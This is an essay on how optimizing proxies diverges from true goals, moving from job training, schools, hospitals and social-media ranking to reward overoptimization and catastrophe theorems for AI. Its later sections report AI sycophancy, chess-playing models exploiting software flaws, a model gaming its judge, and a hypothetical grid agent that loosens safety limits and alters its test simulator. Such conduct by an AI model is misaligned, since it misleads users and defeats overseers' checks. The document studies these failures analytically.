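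Agencies could also game the new measure by giving trainees short-term support, such as a transport allowance, to help them keep a job until the day of the check. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe this history as trial and error, in which officials set measures and local managers learn to game them. Employers revise their metrics for similar reasons.

JTPA also let officials vary the reward for enrolling different groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that when the reward for a group rose, caseworkers enrolled more people from that group, and the additional people were weaker performers. Incentives can thus counteract caseworkers' preference for groups with more promising applicants, though caseworkers can still choose the most promising people within each group.

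### Rewarded and unrewarded tests in schools

In 1996–97, Chicago began holding its public schools and their pupils accountable for test results. According to Courty and Marschke, Brian Jacob found that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply. He also found that teachers put more pupils in special education, held more pupils back a year as a precaution, and shifted their effort away from science and social studies, where little depended on the results. This shift in effort is an example of the displacement in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

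Some teachers in Chicago changed their pupils' test answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classrooms with both unexpected swings in test scores and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers. They estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating appeared to respond strongly to relatively minor changes in incentives. They particularly blame rules with a sharp cut-off, because a few extra marks can then decide whether a school or pupil passes.

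*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that in spring 2002 the district used the cheating algorithm to choose more than 100 classrooms, then retested them under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the algorithm had flagged as likely cheaters. The retest is a useful check because the researchers made their predictions beforehand. The estimate of 4–5% measures how often people cheated, but it provides little evidence about whether pupils in those classrooms learned less than they would have without the incentives.

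A second test with no reward attached comes closer to measuring learning. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and sanctioned schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared these results with Kentucky pupils' scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no consequences for schools. Scores on the state test rose far more. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the tests didn't cover exactly the same material and teachers had good reason to teach what the state had asked for.

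Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) used a stronger design in *Teacher Incentives*. They studied a programme in rural Kenya that offered teachers in randomly chosen schools prizes for their pupils' exam results, so differences between those schools and the others can't come from which schools volunteered. More pupils sat the exams, and scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on those that didn't. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams.

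In Kenya the proxy therefore rose while the measured goal stayed about the same, so a gap opened without a net loss. Critics of test-based pay usually predict a worse result. One reason for the difference may be that the extra preparation supplemented ordinary lessons instead of replacing them.

### Hospital waiting times in England

Publishing or rewarding hospitals' results creates the same problem. Dranove and colleagues studied US report cards that compared providers' results. According to Courty and Marschke's summary of that study, providers responded by treating patients who were less ill, and the overall effect on welfare was negative.

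The best contrary evidence comes from waiting-time targets in English hospitals. From about 2000, the government limited how long patients could wait for planned treatment, published hospitals' ratings and put managers' jobs at risk if they missed the targets. Scotland had a similar health service but did not enforce targets in this way. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared the two countries and found that the English targets cut long waits. It also looked for the harm that the multitask argument predicts, and found little sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched care or that patients left in worse health.

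Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe much more gaming under the same regime. Some ambulance services, for example, recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the eight-minute limit for urgent calls. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because waiting time was counted only from when they came in. Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved greatly, but argue that nobody audited the figures well enough to know how much of the improvement was real.

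These accounts mostly concern different targets. A wait of many months for an operation is hard to disguise, and shortening it is part of the goal, so the measure is closely aligned with the true value. An ambulance crew's arrival time is easier to misreport because it is a single entry that the service itself records. Propper and colleagues also used another country as a comparison and estimated average effects, which can be close to zero even if some hospitals behaved badly. Their result is good evidence that a strong incentive need not do more harm than good, but it can't rule out harm in kinds of care they didn't measure.

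### Two points on a curve

None of these studies measured the goal at more than two strengths of the same incentive.

| Study | Levels of incentive compared | Finding about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Courty and Marschke, US job training | Two: before and after the reward | The measure tracked it somewhat less closely |
| Jacob, Chicago | Two: before and after the policy | Teachers shifted effort away from low-stakes subjects |
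| Koretz and Barron, Kentucky | One, with two tests | It rose much less than the proxy |
| Glewwe and colleagues, Kenya | Two: with and without prizes | No improvement on unrewarded exams |
| Propper and colleagues, England | Two: with and without enforced targets | Shorter waits and little sign of other harm |

Some studies had more variation in the incentive but measured something other than the goal. Courty and colleagues examined who enrolled when rewards changed, and Jacob and Levitt examined how often teachers cheated. England lowered its waiting-time limits in steps, but each step set a new target rather than increasing the reward for meeting the old one.

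A comparison of only two bonus levels can show a benefit, no effect or harm, depending on which two are compared. In the teacher example, a researcher who compared no bonus with $2.50 would report an improvement, one who compared no bonus with $5 would find no effect, and one who compared no bonus with $8 would find a serious loss. Finding the turning point takes at least three levels, and ideally several on each side of it.

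Such data are scarce partly because employers avoid strong incentives where they expect damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the fast-food industry, where franchisees who own their restaurants keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus could let the restaurant or its reputation run down without bearing the cost, as an owner would. Courty and Marschke report that car dealerships give less weight to measures that discourage cooperation or encourage short-term thinking. Ordinary pay data therefore come mostly from incentives that employers expected to be safe, and may understate the damage stronger ones would do.

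## Platforms that rank content by engagement

YouTube and Facebook score posts and use the scores to fill each user's feed, the list of posts they see when they open the app. The audience of people who post there, and often their income, depends on these scores, which gives them an incentive similar to a sales bonus.

To build a feed, a ranking system gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to click on, like or reply to each one, or how long they will spend viewing it. These responses are called engagement. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. The full formula often has hundreds of further terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

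The choice of weights can change which of two posts ranks higher. The invented example below uses a simplified version of Facebook's 2018 point system: 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with 2018 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's dog | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.60 |
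| An insult to a political party | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.12 | 1.15 |

Engagement is a proxy for retention (whether people keep coming back), which is itself a proxy for whether they find the platform worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Companies typically test a new feature for only a week or two before launch, which is too short to see many people stop coming back.

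### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube at first designed its suggestions to produce views. It acknowledged in 2012 that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people watched them, though its later history of its recommendations dates the discovery to 2011. For example, a tennis fan might click on what looked like Wimbledon highlights and find someone in a bedroom talking about the match. A manager linked the remedy, a signal based on time watched, to creators who gamed the system with misleading preview pictures, according to Digital Trends' *YouTube’s ‘Time Watched’ signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*.

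In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased viewing time, first in its suggestions and later in search. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube describes a call from a creator who had quit his job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

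Watch time did not distinguish time well spent from time that viewers regretted. In 2015, three years after the switch, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. It also added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts viewing time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Since few viewers answer, a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would give. Such predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

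Surveys can miss problems too, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore trained classifiers on the judgements of human evaluators, and in 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels that people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

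YouTube says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views. But an average over all videos doesn't show what happens among the few with the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis, which found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world", and more likely to call it "bad for the world", if its reach was in the top 1–2%.

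### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less, and posting less about their own lives. Its staff never established why, but concluded that the spread of professional video probably contributed. In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points for likes, reactions, comments and shares, with multipliers based on how closely the people were connected.

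*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) followed the change through internal documents. In August 2018 tests, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close friends also became more trustworthy and meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined, so the company had evidence of a problem about half a year after the change.

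Publishers and politicians noticed that an angry argument can produce as many comments as a friendly conversation. That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that divisive posts were spreading while its other work struggled. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome (BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic), and neither has a comparison group. But they show how the gap could widen while the formula stayed the same, as creators learned what it rewarded.

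Facebook was slow to fix the problem after finding it. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that spread through long chains of shares. A year later, the company gave less weight to predicted shares and comments down such chains, but only for civic and health content. Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader change but not to launch it if it substantially reduced the company's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that put less weight on comments and shares of political posts.

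Documents show that Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. Staff had warned early on that this could favour spam and clickbait, and in 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry one to zero. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, with no change in their activity.

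Merrill and Oremus also describe a fault that resembles the heavy tails of the worked model. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook demoted a bad post by halving its score, so a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top of the feed.

### What users say they value

In trials, several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, and these users engaged less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a drop of 20% in time spent on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months in 2020, and about 38% fewer posts seen per day on Twitter. However, Facebook's chronological feed had a 70% higher share of posts from untrustworthy sources. The normal ranking used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so these trials don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

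Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

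| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Users therefore valued the engagement feed slightly more overall, but its political tweets less. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the differences grew.

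Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed from the same tweets. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, at least if the goal includes less political hostility.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with the users' self-reported personal values. Users' values correlated positively with those expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those the ranking promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive correlation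 for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If users reply to posts that annoy them, the ranking will show them more such posts, and they may reply again. Epstein and colleagues call this loop a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

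Changing what the ranking rewards has had small effects on attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The experiment ran for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added reliable news. On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

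Users reported slightly worse experiences. The trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with opponents or views of political violence. Earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram, which restored chronological feeds or limited reshares, had also found no effect on polarization. The alternative feeds worked only on desktop computers, which may have weakened their effect.

None of these trials could measure how creators adapt to a change in ranking, which is the effect BuzzFeed and the Polish party described. Creators write for the whole platform, and giving a few thousand users a different feed hardly changes which posts do well.

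### Tests that last long enough

Some experiments changed direction when companies let them run:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

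In both cases, a short test favoured ranking more purely by engagement, and a long test favoured quality. A team that launched features based on two-week results would have made the wrong choice both times, even if it cared only about how much people used the platform.

Google found the same problem with advertisements. Suppose that users accustomed to L ads on a page click each one with probability 2% × (1 − L/8). With four ads, Google gets four clicks per 100 pages. If it switches to six, it gets six clicks at first, because users still click each ad 1% of the time. Once they learn to ignore ads more often, the rate falls to 0.5% and Google gets only three clicks. Short tests would favour adding ads at every level, although four ads get the most clicks in the long run.

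Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured this learning. Google showed two groups different ads for about three months, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned earlier. To track the change as it happened, Google also compared the treated group with people who saw that group's ads for only one day.

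Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new stable level along a roughly exponential curve. The quality of the ads they had seen predicted whether their willingness rose or fell. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reports that both users and the business benefited.

However, users who click less on ads don't necessarily value the service less. Facebook left ads out of some users' feeds for nine years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook and found no significant difference between those with and without ads.

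### Switching ranking on and off

Most of these experiments compare two rankings, so they can show that a gap exists but not how it grows. Google's experiments come closest to varying optimization power, because they included several levels of advertising, and larger changes had larger effects. But some of the ten changes altered the ranking instead of the number of ads, and the outcome measured was willingness to click. The effects levelled off over time under a fixed treatment, which doesn't imply that the damage levels off as the number of ads increases.

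Facebook used four different weights for angry reactions, but changing a weight changes the proxy, not how hard the system optimizes it. Stronger optimization would mean picking the 20 highest-scoring posts from 10,000 candidates instead of from 100, or predicting each user's reactions more accurately. A direct test could randomly assign users to different mixtures of engagement ranking and chronological order, then ask how much they valued what they saw. To include how creators respond, the test would have to vary the mixture across whole countries or platforms.

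### Chatbots and approval

Chatbot developers can make a similar mistake by training on users' approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to the combined effect of several changes. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

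OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return daily, so approval and use had both favoured the flattering model.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the proxy and the goal separately. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The study again compares two conditions, and willingness to make amends is only part of what a user might want from advice. Still, it shows that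 a developer who selects for satisfaction or repeat use could favour the model that gives worse advice.

### Two readings of repeated revision

YouTube has replaced or supplemented its main metric several times, and Facebook has repeatedly changed its ranking weights. On a pessimistic reading, every metric failed once creators and ranking systems had optimized for it long enough, and each replacement created a new gap between metric and goal. For example, YouTube's problem shifted from misleading thumbnails to viewing that users regretted, and Facebook's shifted from passive video watching to angry comments.

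This history also gives some reason for optimism, because people noticed each of these faults and acted on it, often with losses the company could easily absorb. YouTube lost a fifth of its views but gained viewing time. Facebook stopped rewarding anger without any measured loss of activity. Regularly revising the metric may keep the gap small even if any single metric would eventually fail, much as fresh labels help a reward model.

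Which reading fits depends partly on who is harmed. When a fault eventually drives users away, the company can see the loss in its own figures and profits from fixing the fault. It has less reason to fix a fault that harms people outside the platform, or one that users dislike but don't leave over. Facebook's delay in acting on long chains of shares is the clearest example. The company had evidence of harm and a tested remedy, but its chief executive was unwilling to give up much engagement for it.

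Outsiders can't tell from the surviving records whether the repairs recovered everything that was lost. YouTube wrote the account of its own history, and Frances Haugen, a whistleblower who was warning about harm, released the Facebook documents. Neither company has published a measure of users' judgement on the same scale before and after each revision.

Repairs took three days for GPT-4o and about three years for the angry emoji. OpenAI could restore the previous model, and the flattery was so crude that users mocked it in public. Flattery just strong enough to bring users back would have given the company much less reason to investigate.

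## Predicting far stronger optimization from weak optimizers

Every optimizer in the measured cases was far weaker than the ones in arguments about catastrophe. To predict what a much stronger optimizer would do to the goal, researchers have to extend a curve beyond its data, and they can't determine which curve to extend just from how well it fits that data.

### Three curves through the same two points

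Suppose an experimenter measures a gain in true reward of 1.0 at d = 1 and 1.8 at d = 3, where d is again the square root of KL. At least three simple curves pass through both points:

- a parabola, R = d(1.2 − 0.2d), the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n
- a logarithmic curve, R = d(1 − 0.364 log d), the form they fitted to reinforcement learning
- a plateau, R = 1.8(1 − e^(−0.81d²))

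| d | KL (nats) | Parabola | Logarithmic curve | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | −8.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 400 | −56.0 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

At d = 2, the parabola and the logarithmic curve differ by about 0.1, which noise could easily hide. At d = 10, the parabola predicts a loss of 8 and the logarithmic curve a gain of 1.6. A measurement at d = 5 would distinguish all three curves, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to reach that point.

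Real data can also fit more than one curve. Rafailov and colleagues found that a parabola and a logarithmic curve fitted their win rates about equally well. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also tried a power law, R = d(a − b·d^γ). The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic form. With γ at 0.2, a power law through the two points above differs from the logarithmic curve by only 0.02 at d = 2, but at d = 10 it gives 0.5 while the logarithmic curve gives 1.6.

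Gao and colleagues' successful prediction for best-of-n is good evidence for the parabola, but only up to d = 3.2.

### Why the fitted laws must fail somewhere

The parabola and the logarithmic curve have no lower limit. Gao and colleagues write that the b term leads to an unbounded loss as optimization increases without limit. This can't be literally true of a score with a lowest possible value, such as a win rate.

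Even without a fixed scale, the loss has a limit, as it did in the small simulated worlds. A model that writes answers of limited length has a worst possible answer, and once it always gives the answer with the highest proxy score, its score on the goal stops changing.

However, a floor on the score doesn't limit the harm. A scale from 1 to 10 gives a 1 to a program that does nothing and may also give a 1 to a program that shuts down a hospital. The worst possible harm also depends on what the model can do, so it may increase when developers connect the model to new tools.

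### Reasons to expect worse than the trend

A smooth trend can end abruptly, as it did when Pan and colleagues' larger networks found a different strategy. Rare exploits can also break a trend. If an experimenter draws 60,000 outputs and finds no exploit, they can be 95% confident that exploits occur in fewer than about 1 in 20,000 outputs. An optimizer that considers a million outputs could still find about 50.

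Stronger optimizers are also likely to have more ways to act. No amount of data on a model that can only write text would show how often an agent that can edit its evaluator's files would do so.

A powerful system can change the conditions under which people judge it. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do. They expect such feedback to grow with a system's influence, but leave it out of their main argument because the research is still preliminary. If they are right, experiments on weak systems would miss most of this effect.

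An optimizer that understands its evaluator may break the trend as well. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that adversarial effects will arrive with sudden changes that their curves don't capture. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the software once they inferred that their opponent was too strong to beat legally. Tests against weaker opponents might not have revealed this behavior.

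### Reasons to expect better

More capable systems may better understand what people want. In SpecBench, stronger coding models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests. If skill at the real task grows faster than skill at exploiting the proxy, a trend measured on weak models overestimates the gap for stronger ones. However, understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee following it, and a model needs much of the same understanding to fool a judge.

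Extending a curve for a fixed proxy may overstate the loss, because proxies improve too. A future optimizer will probably face a better reward model than the ones in these experiments. People also correct a proxy's faults, as dairy breeders and YouTube did, but only if they notice the faults in time and the optimizer doesn't prevent the correction.

A trained system may not pursue its proxy, because training uses the proxy to adjust a model without necessarily making it the model's aim. For example, a teacher who was promoted for her pupils' good marks may have come to care about teaching. She might never consider altering their answers, even though that would raise the marks further.

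Maier and colleagues treat this mismatch between a model and its training objective as a further danger, because nobody can fully characterize what the model pursues instead. But the mismatch also weakens the prediction that a model will search for the most extreme errors in its proxy.

### Grace's objections and a reply

The best-known list of such objections is Grace's (2022) *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The case begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Its supporters expect this because goal-directed systems are economically valuable and because training may produce them unintentionally. They also cite "coherence arguments" for thinking that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more.

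Grace objects that "goal-directed" is a vague term. A system could be goal-directed enough to finish a week's work without searching every possible plan for the highest score, but extending a curve to extreme optimization assumes a system that does search that way.

Grace also argues that AI systems won't necessarily develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values, and that humans don't owe their dominance to individual intelligence alone. The second point concerns the size of the loss more than the gap, since a system with a badly flawed goal does limited damage if it can't outcompete everyone else. She concludes that the argument for existential risk is not overwhelmingly strong, but accepts that much is uncertain.

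Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that the values AI systems adopt could differ from human values more than people commonly acknowledge, and list open questions that would need answers to settle the dispute.

The image experiments support both sides. Ordinary classifiers did well on real photographs but learned something very different from what people meant, while image generators guided by a classifier mostly kept producing recognizable pictures.

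### Whether access to a model makes it controllable

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Two facts support their view. Developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, which no employer can do with a worker's brain. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text in which people express their values, so developers don't have to teach them human preferences from scratch.

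Neither fact settles the matter, because developers can read a network's numbers without understanding what they do, and a model that knows what people value may still learn to satisfy a flawed judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the developers had full access to a language model trained on human text, and training still taught it to write for the judge instead of doing the task. But they could discard that model, and their access would make it easier to study what went wrong.

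### A theorem about very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes extreme optimization directly instead of extrapolating from weaker optimizers. In its model, a designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that produce them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

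They compare the result with two baselines. One is the best result possible for a policy chosen without information about the environment or the goal. For instance, a robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective unrelated to the designer's goal. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

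Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set between these baselines. The agent then does as badly as an uninformed policy or worse. The definition covers net losses of very different sizes, so a catastrophe need not mean human extinction.

Their theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep the agent's average result at or above the threshold. In a simple version, each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. If a share s of outcomes is safe and the threshold is V, the proxy needs at least

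(1/p) · [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

bits of information. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes get rarer, because the designer then needs more information to pick one out. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The proxy therefore has to work like a long contingency plan that ranks a safe outcome above the unsafe ones in almost any situation. With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum is:

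| Chance that a given outcome is attainable (p) | If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe | If 1 in a million is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

The requirement roughly doubles if safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer, but it grows by a factor of a million if each outcome becomes a million times harder to attain.

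Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This seems to overstate what the theorem requires. The designer needs enough information to identify some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. That would take terabytes only if the share of outcomes that are safe were so small that, written as a decimal, it had trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

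Half a gigabyte would still be too much to collect from human comparisons alone. Each comparison gives at most one bit about the goal, so the designer would need about four billion of them. Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 in their largest dataset. Language models also train on enormous amounts of ordinary text, which carries information about what people want, but how much of that information ends up in a reward model is unknown.

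### How well the assumptions fit present systems

| Assumption | Fit with present systems |
|---|---|
| The reward depends only on outcomes | Partial: reinforcement learning often rewards results, but imitating human text rewards the actions themselves |
| The proxy never changes | Good within many training runs, poor over longer periods, since developers retrain and repair reward models |
| The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy | Poor: search is imperfect, and developers stop training early or penalize large changes |
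| The agent keeps maximizing the proxy in use | Uncertain: most deployed models have fixed parameters and don't explicitly maximize a reward |
| Rewards are independent between outcomes or groups of outcomes | Poor: reward models make useful predictions about answers that nobody has compared |
| The possible outcomes reveal nothing about the goal | Doubtful: people have built roads, hospitals and laws to suit their preferences |
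| Competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is much worse than an uninformed policy | Plausible for an agent with great power, doubtful for a chatbot that only writes text |

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But they acknowledge that deployed models with fixed parameters don't explicitly optimize an objective. Some researchers worry that such models may still behave as if they did, a question Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

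The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. A second version relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The requirement then depends on the chance of attaining any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues expect that chance to remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments.

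This may hold for narrow groups but not for broad ones. If an agent could achieve some version of "the power stayed on and nobody got hurt" in nine environments out of ten, and all those versions were equally good, the minimum would be only a few bits. Much therefore depends on whether people's preferences are based on broad features like these or on countless details.

The theorem also assumes, rather than derives, that pursuing an arbitrary goal is dangerous. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model with independent rewards, but there an uninformative proxy produces an average answer, so poor information leads to no gain instead of a net loss. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an arbitrary outcome is much worse than the result of an uninformed policy. This assumption is reasonable for a powerful agent in a world that people have arranged to suit themselves, but it needs separate evidence.

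Marklund and colleagues give an invented example of how the danger could arise. An energy company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid. The proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that made random changes would probably never get its code accepted.

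The company could repair this proxy once it noticed the fault. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually rule out any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

### Why limited capability can be safe and useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will give a better result than an uninformed policy, however little information the designer can convey. They model optimization by starting with the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward). A larger λ means stronger optimization.

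The proof concerns the first small step of optimization. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true reward, shifting some probability towards policies with higher proxy rewards also shifts it, on average, towards policies with higher true rewards. The true reward must therefore rise at first, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others.

A hypothetical example shows why more optimization can undo the benefit. Suppose 60% of the starting policies do nothing and score 0 on both proxy reward and true reward. Another 39.9% are useful and score 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are harmful, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

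| Optimization strength (λ) | Chance of a harmful policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 48% | −0.01 |
| 5 | 98% | −0.96 |

Weak optimization mostly replaces idle policies with useful ones, but strong optimization finds the few harmful policies that have exceptionally high proxy rewards. Limited capability is useful here because the proxy contains some real information about the goal, and it is safe because the agent rarely finds the policies where the proxy is most wrong.

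The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is or where optimization should stop. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every proxy helps. Maier and colleagues also favour limiting optimization, and suggest that developers could do so by restricting the model's size.

A limit also rules out whatever a more capable system could have achieved. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. The designer could comment on its actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. Their theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't cover such a system. It is still unknown whether this approach would prevent a catastrophe.

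### Observations that would change the forecast

| Test | Result that suggests larger losses | Result that suggests smaller losses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the goal at much greater KL, with the formula chosen beforehand | The goal falls well below the prediction | The prediction holds at ten times the distance used to fit it |
| Use more capable models with the same proxy, tools and search budget | The gap stays small, then jumps | The gap shrinks even where cheating is easy |
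| Add evaluators that share no training data with the proxy | Only the evaluator used in training reports an improvement | Independent evaluators also report an improvement |
| Optimize hard in situations unlike the proxy's training data | The optimizer finds outcomes that the proxy badly misjudges | The proxy still ranks outcomes correctly |
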